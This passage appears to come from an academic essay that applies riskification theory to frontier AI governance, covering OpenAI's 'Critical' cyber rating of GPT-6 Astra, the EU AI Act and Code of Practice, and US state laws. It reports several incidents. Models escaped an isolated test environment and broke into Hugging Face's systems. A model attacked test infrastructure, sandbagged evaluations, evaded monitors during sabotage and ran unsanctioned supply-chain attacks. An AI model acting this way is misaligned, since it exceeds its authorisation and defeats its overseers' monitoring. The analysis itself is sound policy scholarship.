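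Riskification is supposed to produce lasting programs, but it is less certain that company safety programs will last. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. By August, OpenAI was also preparing another version of its safety framework. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and building codes change too. But a developer that falls short of its own framework can rewrite it, except where the law now prevents this, whereas a town usually cannot rewrite its building code in the month when its new town hall fails an inspection.

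### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to its hardest case so far, a model then called Astra. The company was already dealing with an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of other models, with reduced safeguards, when those models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to.

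On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

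OpenAI paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also tightened access to the model's files and the network, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

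OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the tests behind the rating, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

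On a literal reading, OpenAI did what its framework required, because the new safeguards were in place by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical. On a stricter reading, the purpose of acting on doubt is to apply the rules for Critical models as soon as nobody can rule out that level, so OpenAI should have stopped all further development on August 7. The framework leaves which reading applies to the company's judgment.

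OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming its "Critical" rating. Under the framework, that rating requires stronger safeguards but does not by itself bar release, and OpenAI judged that it had the necessary safeguards. OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm if malicious users exploited it or if it attacked something without authorization.

OpenAI relied on refusals, automatic filters and limits on access to guard against malicious users. Only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and a program for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

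OpenAI relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorized action, and on software that monitors the model's reasoning and can stop the model. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of cases, while Astra never attempted one.

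The remaining risk was not trivial, and OpenAI disclosed some of it in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that the model had been following instructions. In late September the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The tests were different, so this finding does not contradict OpenAI's result, but it suggests that a perfect score on a test modeled on a past incident is modest evidence about future incidents.

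In December the AI Security Institute published its results on the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its researchers had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November.

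According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed its design. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The models tested hypotheses and made or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

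That support is strongest for the condition about new attacks on well-defended targets. A test on a single simulated company cannot show that a model can break into many real critical systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In an earlier outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Still, OpenAI's rating requires only one of the two conditions, and the setup error alone probably doesn't explain why the model succeeded in all 23 completed runs.

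The institute's tests are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was right to release the models. Its researchers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so they measured what the models could do rather than what a customer could get them to do. The release depended on OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

The case fits riskification closely in most respects. OpenAI had written the rule in advance and acted before it was certain. It broke no law, kept the model on the market and told the public about a danger it had not eliminated. An actor who believed that Astra threatened the nation's survival could hardly have accepted the remaining danger. The case fits riskification less well when it comes to what OpenAI's safeguards acted on.

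### Governing the model or governing society

Corry's riskification works mainly on the referent object, the thing to be protected. The cities that Barquet and colleagues studied prepared for floods because they could not stop the rain. Safety frameworks do nearly the reverse, with many rules for the model and its developer and very few for the hospitals, banks and power companies that an attack would hit. In the warehouse example, they are like rules for the factory that produces the solvents.

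The best argument that company safety frameworks are not riskification starts from the possibility that a model acts on its own, which would make it a threat in Corry's terms. OpenAI isolates such a model, monitors it and keeps a means of stopping it within seconds. These measures contain an adversary but do nothing to make society less vulnerable, for example by making hospitals better able to cope if containment fails. An analyst who applies Corry's definition strictly could therefore accept that companies manage risk but deny that they riskify anything, because riskification is a way of treating a society and companies have no authority over one.

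The best argument on the other side uses Corry's main case, climate policy, which includes both sea walls and emissions targets that govern the source of the danger. Corry counted both as risk politics because the people who burn the fuel belong to the society that suffers the damage, and governments can regulate them. AI developers also belong to that society. Their models are commercial products that other companies build into their own work, so governing how developers train and sell them is a way of governing society. When a person misuses a model, the model is only one of the conditions that made the harm possible.

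The capability thresholds offer some further support. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability by what a model can do to well-defended targets. If defenses improve enough, a model that once met the definition will no longer meet it. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends partly on society's resilience, although the framework gives the company no means of increasing it.

On balance, the climate comparison is convincing for misuse, which these frameworks first concentrated on, but less so for a model that acts without authorization. Such a model is more like a dangerous virus kept in a sealed laboratory. The virus is a direct cause of harm, and its keepers contain it by following permanent rules, without suspending ordinary politics. Corry's scheme has no obvious place for this routine containment of a threat. Such containment resembles riskification only in its permanence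 and safety margins, and it is not securitization because nobody breaks a rule.

Some recent policy does try to make the endangered society less vulnerable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. It asks governments to require AI developers and users to secure their systems, and to help modernize cyber defenses. On this account, controls on models mostly give defenders time. They cannot stop other developers from reaching the same level, so lasting safety has to come from better software, maintenance and recovery.

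British officials describe the danger in much the same way. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, who expected more attacks because of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", not because AI had made new kinds of attack possible. His explanation fits Corry's concept of riskification, since it blames the conditions and hardly mentions an enemy. After the December tests, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it advised them to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

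This is riskification in the full sense, and it depends on people whom no safety framework covers. OpenAI can decide which customers may use Astra's hacking abilities, but it cannot make a water company replace 15-year-old software.

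## Laws and official risk assessments

Laws could prepare society for an attack as well as control the model, because a legislature, unlike an AI company, can give orders to water utilities. The EU already does some of this through cybersecurity law. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires operators in water, energy, health care and other essential sectors to manage the security of their networks. Laws on AI itself deal mostly with the companies that build it and, to a lesser degree, with the organizations that use it. They still strengthen the case that frontier AI governance is riskified, because they turn a procedure that companies could abandon into a lasting duty.

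### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for state legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lists the Act's four categories as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

Practices with unacceptable risk are illegal, including some kinds of social scoring, manipulating people with techniques they cannot notice, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with few exceptions, reading emotions at work or in school. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must set up a system for managing its risks, use suitable data, arrange human oversight and show that the product complies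 with the law. Providers of limited-risk systems mostly have to be open about them, so a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Providers of minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have no special duties.

None of the prohibited practices threatens a state's survival. Legislators judged them incompatible with people's rights and banned them permanently by ordinary legislation. But the Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where one would most expect the language of threats. The Act is therefore weak evidence of how European governments treat AI when they have an adversary in mind.

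These categories depend on what a system is for, so they fit frontier models poorly. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

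The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Regulators can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but the count is a weak indicator of what the model can do. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance for these models assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the European Commission explore thresholds based on capabilities.

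### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it delayed many of the high-risk duties and added new prohibitions. According to National Law Review, it left the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, on their original timetable.

| Date | What begins to apply |
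|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and most remaining duties of openness |
| December 2, 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and a duty to mark AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August 2026 |
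| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery |

A frontier developer therefore already has to meet its main duties under the Act. According to HaystackID, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, order changes and impose fines. Fines for providers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the December date. The new bans cover AI for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, including the "nudifier" apps mentioned in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

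The delay affects the Act's high-risk rules, which bind hospitals, employers, banks and public authorities that use AI. The systemic-risk rules bind only a handful of developers. For at least another year, the Act will therefore govern the makers of the most capable models more fully than the institutions that depend on AI. In Corry's terms, it will do less during that time to change the referent object than legislators intended.

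The law firm Cooley explains that the delay came about because the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready, and because industry and member states had complained about the pace. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states then bargained over new dates, which politicized part of an otherwise riskified law. Developers of frontier models already had detailed guidance, so there was less reason to give them more time. Their treatment therefore does not show that Europeans consider frontier models too dangerous to bargain over.

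### Risk tiers and safety margins in the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 and describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must meet the same legal duties another way. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text.

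A signatory must write a safety framework, much like those companies already had, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each of these, the company defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Despite their name, they are mainly capability thresholds, because the chapter requires companies to define them by what a model can do and makes estimates of risk optional. The company must separately estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may use words such as "moderate" or "critical".

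The company also writes acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks meet those criteria both individually and together. If they do not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary keep the model off the market or recall it. The same applies if the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

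CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, which prevents them from adjusting it just before a release. This slightly overstates the restriction, because a company may update its framework at any time if the result is still state of the art. It must record how and why it made the change and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days. A company that relaxes a threshold to release a model will therefore have to give a written explanation to a regulator that can fine it. This requirement constrains companies, but less than a public limit on risk would.

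When the company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, because the model might improve afterwards, testers might have failed to bring out its full abilities, or users might get around the safeguards. The chapter sets no minimum size for the margin.

Corry's margins are broader than the Code's, since they allow spending on safety beyond what costs and benefits alone would justify. The Code's margin mainly corrects for error. For example, someone loading an elevator with a scale that may read ten kilos too low should allow for those ten kilos, however much risk they accept. The company must also explain its margin in a report to the AI Office before the model goes on sale, so it cannot simply appeal to prudence.

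The chapter's introductory principles require scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves room for ordinary trade-offs. They also recognize the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but the only stated consequence is that companies should take current trends into account when looking for risks. Under the most precautionary passage, companies will often have to use state-of-the-art measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk by simpler means. This puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.

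The chapter comes closest to Corry's definition where it lists the sources of systemic risk. Alongside a model's abilities, it includes the number and motivation of potential attackers, the balance between attack and defense, and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect. These are conditions of possibility for harm in the full sense, since many of them lie in society. The remedies are much narrower. Almost all of them act on the model or its developer, though the chapter also suggests, as an option, that companies offer other people tools for reducing the risk. A developer that finds hospitals badly defended must include this in its assessment, but the chapter does not require anyone to defend them better.

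After release, companies must keep monitoring their models and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The chapter prescribes a form, a deadline and an analysis of causes even for an incident that disables a power grid.

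This work needs permanent staff. The experts who led the drafting supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. A few people can use emergency powers for a short time, but a regulator that is supposed to read every framework and incident report has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they supervise.

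### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. These laws largely require companies to publish how they manage risk, and let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same revenue threshold, and Illinois's similar SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. A fixed compute threshold is risky here too. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below it, which is the opposite of what worried the EU's experts.

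SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
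- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its bill would also have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

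All of these figures are far below a threat to survival. A billion dollars is roughly the damage from a bad storm, and California's economy would recover from it. The definition resembles the way insurers and emergency planners describe disasters. Before SB 53 passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee told legislators that frontier risks were "speculative and remote" for the moment but could be catastrophic "or even existential". It then asked them to consider the trade-offs of possible solutions. A securitizing claim is supposed to push such questions aside, but the committee raised them in the same paragraph in which it mentioned existential risk.

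Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must explain in general terms what they removed. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

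Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Although the office is an emergency agency, its role here is closer to how aviation authorities learn from near misses than to securitization. It collects the reports and publishes anonymized summaries, and the reports give it no power to shut down a model.

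According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York, by contrast, mostly rely on what companies report about themselves. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but a company with a lenient framework could pass easily.

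California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with as much as 3% under the EU Act. The fines alone are unlikely to stop a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The laws probably matter more because they make false statements and broken commitments unlawful. A company that broke a promise in its published framework used to risk only its reputation, but now California's attorney general can sue it. The company can still change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

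### The International AI Safety Report

Laws like these depend on somebody knowing which dangers are plausible. Governments have tried to identify these dangers jointly through the *International AI Safety Report*, which originated at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists the summit's four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Delegates seemed fairly confident that testing, evaluation and more public visibility could keep the risks manageable. They considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential danger, but agreed to work out which decisions nobody should hand over to an AI system.

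China's attendance influenced how people talked about cybersecurity. The discussion seemed to concern only non-state attackers, although many people in Washington regarded China itself as a major concern. CSIS suggests that naming a rival would have been out of place after so much effort to bring the rivals together. The language of risk helped diplomacy by letting governments discuss a common danger without accusing one another, but it also left out a danger that some of them were treating as a threat elsewhere.

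Critics objected to the summit's choice of dangers. US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm is not also an existential threat to an older person. She was arguing that the referent object should include individuals as well as humanity. Most of the civil society groups that came for the summit were not invited to it and met separately in London.

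The participating governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The second edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

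The second edition fits riskification well. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. It also has a chapter on societal resilience, which most safety frameworks leave out. But it makes no policy recommendations, experts rather than governments decide its contents, and no state has to accept its conclusions or act on them. Riskification requires a plan of action as well as a description of danger, and Odeyemi's test for the climate convention would also require states to approve it. The report gives governments a shared starting point for such a plan.

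### AI as a hostile Other

The most detailed application of Corry's model to AI policy is *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Vilnius University on how the EU defined AI-related security between 2018 and 2024. Lingevičius analyzed strategies, reports, resolutions and legal texts, compared them with documents from other actors, and conducted interviews. He treated the EU as one speaker and did not trace disagreements between its institutions, so the study is better at showing which ideas the documents share than who promoted them.

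Lingevičius looks for four elements of riskification, three of which come from Corry. In the EU's case, the referent objects are fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety. The conditions of possibility for harm include intrusion into people's lives, discrimination and the growing autonomy of machines. The program for governing these conditions consists of regulation, assessments and human oversight. Lingevičius adds the fourth element, international engagement, because AI crosses borders and Corry's model is unclear about where a risk begins and ends.

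He concludes that the EU riskified AI, and describes the result with three concepts. The first, "agentic security", means that people keep control and decision-making power over current and future AI. The EU pursues it through the second, technocracy, with standard procedures, expert knowledge and responsibilities spread across many bodies. The third is the "fortress", which describes how the EU behaves abroad. It binds everyone who wants to enter its market to its rules, tries to depend less on other powers, and encourages them to copy its approach.

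The finding about technocracy fits the Code of Practice well, which suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The finding about a fortress is weaker, because a study that adds a category for the EU's relations with the outside world is more likely to find a line between inside and outside. Rules that bind foreign sellers are also weak evidence of a fortress, since many ordinary product laws do the same, including the EU's rules on toys. The EU's wish to depend less on foreign technology is better evidence.

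Lingevičius concludes that the EU casts AI itself as the Other, a term for an outsider against whom a group defines itself. The paper describes an antagonism between humans and machines, in which humans try to stay dominant. This is hard to reconcile with some official statements. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called AI "always neutral", and the EU's definitions describe AI as a collection of data, algorithms and computing power. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who served on the EU's expert group, welcomed the technical definition because it did not treat AI as a kind of Frankenstein's monster. Lingevičius bases the argument on the EU's insistence on human control, which would be odd if AI were a neutral tool.

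The Code of Practice, which the Commission published after the period he studied, provides more direct evidence. It mostly avoids the language of threats, and uses "risk modelling" instead of the common term "threat modelling" because the latter has a special meaning in cybersecurity. But its definition of insider threats covers "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", and includes a model that copies itself out of the company's computers alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. SB 53 similarly describes models doing things that would be crimes if a human did them.

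If riskification can include a hostile Other, the claim that risk politics needs no enemy looks doubtful. Aanonsen and Knudsen's "subjects of insecurity" had already raised a similar problem about the people whom risk methods single out. But Corry's own claim is narrower. In a passage that Morsut and Engen quote, he writes that riskification does not involve exceptional measures against "external and ungovernable threatening others". This does not rule out an Other that is threatening but neither external nor ungovernable.

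The EU's documents present AI as a powerful but unreliable Other that is only partly external, since European companies build it, hospitals and offices use it, and the EU wants more of it. They also treat AI as governable. The whole program assumes that tests, access controls and human oversight will work, and nobody breaks ordinary rules to counter AI. Riskification can therefore include an enemy of sorts, as long as institutions believe they can manage it by ordinary means. Lingevičius's findings contradict the broader claim that thinking in terms of risk removes hostility from politics.

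The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Such a model would be ungovernable in Corry's sense, and so a threat. European law treats the circumstances that could lead to loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and weak oversight, as risks to assess and reduce. It provides much less guidance on what to do if those precautions fail.

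## The case that frontier AI is being securitized

In June 2026, American officials apparently concluded that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. They had no published procedure for such a failure. The Commerce Department sent the company a confidential letter on a Friday afternoon, and by that night nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more restricted model behind it. People who think governments are securitizing frontier AI find this episode more revealing than years of routine testing and reporting.

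Those who argue that frontier AI is being securitized start with 2023, when scientists and company leaders warned that AI might wipe out humanity, while security commissions in Washington were already describing AI as a contest with China. By 2026, people with the power to act had adopted this language. President Trump made the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, responsible for deciding which models count as especially dangerous. The Commerce Department then used export controls to cut off customers' access to two models. The NSA reportedly asked companies to stop a line of research, and a senator called AI a national emergency. On this view, safety frameworks and incident reports govern a model only until an official decides it is too dangerous to be left to them.

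Most of these events are well documented, but securitization requires more than alarm and strong measures. Someone must claim that survival is at stake, an audience must accept that claim and, on the stricter definition, actors must break a rule. Any of these can occur without the others.

### A sentence about extinction

The clearest claim about survival is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors at Chinese universities. No leaders of Meta had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*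 (2023).

The referent object is humanity, so the statement looks like a macrosecuritizing move. It is less clear whether its grammar is that of securitization or riskification. The signatories speak of mitigating a risk, and one of their two comparisons, pandemics, is a danger that health agencies routinely manage. They propose no measures, exceptional or otherwise. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "guardrails" and new institutions, which sounds like riskification, but he also asked for as much effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war.

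The statement's audience is also hard to identify. The center hoped to open up discussion and to let experts see how many others shared their worry. It cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. But the statement proposed no extraordinary measures for the public to accept. Governments had the power to act, and five months later their delegates at Bletchley Park judged that existing systems posed no existential danger and commissioned a scientific report. The three company heads went on building more capable models. The statement probably made AI safety a more respectable subject for ministers, but nobody broke an ordinary rule because of it.

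### Why national claims tend to win

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears offered an explanation for why warnings of this kind lead to so little. In *Existential security* (2020), he had argued that security policy should put the survival of humanity at its center. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a paper also titled *Existential security*, suspected that this might globalize power instead. Sears's doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), asked why states so rarely adopt such a policy. Its cases ranged from atomic energy in the 1940s to biological weapons, the ozone layer and AI.

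As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, there is no world government to act for humanity, so a macrosecuritizing move needs the great powers to agree. They may be able to agree when claims about humanity's survival prevail, but when claims about national survival prevail, each power puts its own strength first, even if this makes everyone less safe. Sears considers this the main reason that past attempts failed. Buzan and Wæver had noticed that states make more durable referent objects than humanity does, perhaps because a state has a clear rival to define itself against.

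The classic example is atomic energy, which the United States proposed placing under an international authority in 1946. Many scientists supported the idea because they believed an arms race could destroy civilization. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would rely on the other's good faith, and within a few years both had the bomb.

Sears's thesis is close to true by definition, because Sears counts a macrosecuritization as failed if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, and national rivalry almost always weakens a common response. The thesis is more informative about how macrosecuritization fails, but there are other explanations. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the same atomic negotiations and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They found that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to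 "eternalize" global dangers, which seems to mean treating them as permanent. A danger that people regard as permanent is a natural candidate for riskification, so a macrosecuritization could fail without any national claim defeating it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also doubt that the referent object matters as much as Sears thinks. They put more weight on whether states fear the technology or each other. The United States gave up its biological weapons program for its own reasons, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only afterwards. Similarly, Washington might force AI companies to guard their model files against Chinese spies, which would also keep the files from terrorists. But if a government believes that a rival is about to build a decisive AI system, it might attack the rival's data centers.

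Applied to AI, Sears's thesis predicts that the warning about extinction would go mostly unanswered while national security officials gained influence. By 2024, writing about AI already included both warnings of extinction and arguments about national security. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that presents the US-led "free world" as in danger, mainly from China.

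### Threat and risk in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have made the most systematic study of how American institutions talk about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN, and *The New York Times*, and labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They recorded how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

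"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" occurred 383 times, about a third as often as "risk". "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a much higher ratio of risk to threat than in the texts overall. "Militarization" coincided with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to the overall ratio.

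The sharpest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president.

| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's executive order (2023) | National Security Commission (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

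"Risk" accounts for another 42.24% of the codings in Biden's order. The commission referred to China 696 times. The researchers conclude that the two grammars divide by institution: executive departments mostly describe risks to manage, while defense and security bodies describe adversaries. Two of the 25 texts contained neither grammar, including a 2024 State Department statement that the researchers class as ordinary politics.

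These counts show differences in vocabulary that are too large to be accidents of phrasing, but they are much weaker evidence about securitization. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral briefings for legislators and doesn't seek emergency powers. The report discusses armies because its subject is AI and national security. Such counts can't distinguish describing military rivalry from using it to justify breaking a rule.

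The selection of texts limits the findings too. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample cannot show how much of American AI policy uses either grammar. The two documents in the table also come from different presidencies. Most of the threat-oriented texts date from Donald Trump's first term, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president's politics might explain the difference. They left the question open, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the government's use of AI mostly dealt with indirect consequences, much as Biden's did.

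Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call both grammars securitization and treat riskification as one of its two forms, whereas Corry keeps the two separate. Biden's order therefore securitizes AI on their usage but is a clear case of riskification on his, and the same choice of terms determines whether most of the executive branch's texts count as securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells defend their usage by noting that the order treats AI as more serious than other risks and names national security as something to protect. But they also write that its main demand on developers, to report training and test results above a certain threshold, would be normal in aviation or medicine, which fits Corry's narrower usage better.

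They class the extinction statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI to nuclear war. They class three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based. These also warn of existential danger to humanity, but propose research and international governance. The distinction is weak because the extinction statement is a single sentence, which leaves no room for a plan, and omitting a plan is not the same as demanding emergency powers.

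A text also cannot show whether its audience agreed. That evidence has to come from officials' actions, and there were many in 2026.

### The June order on access before release

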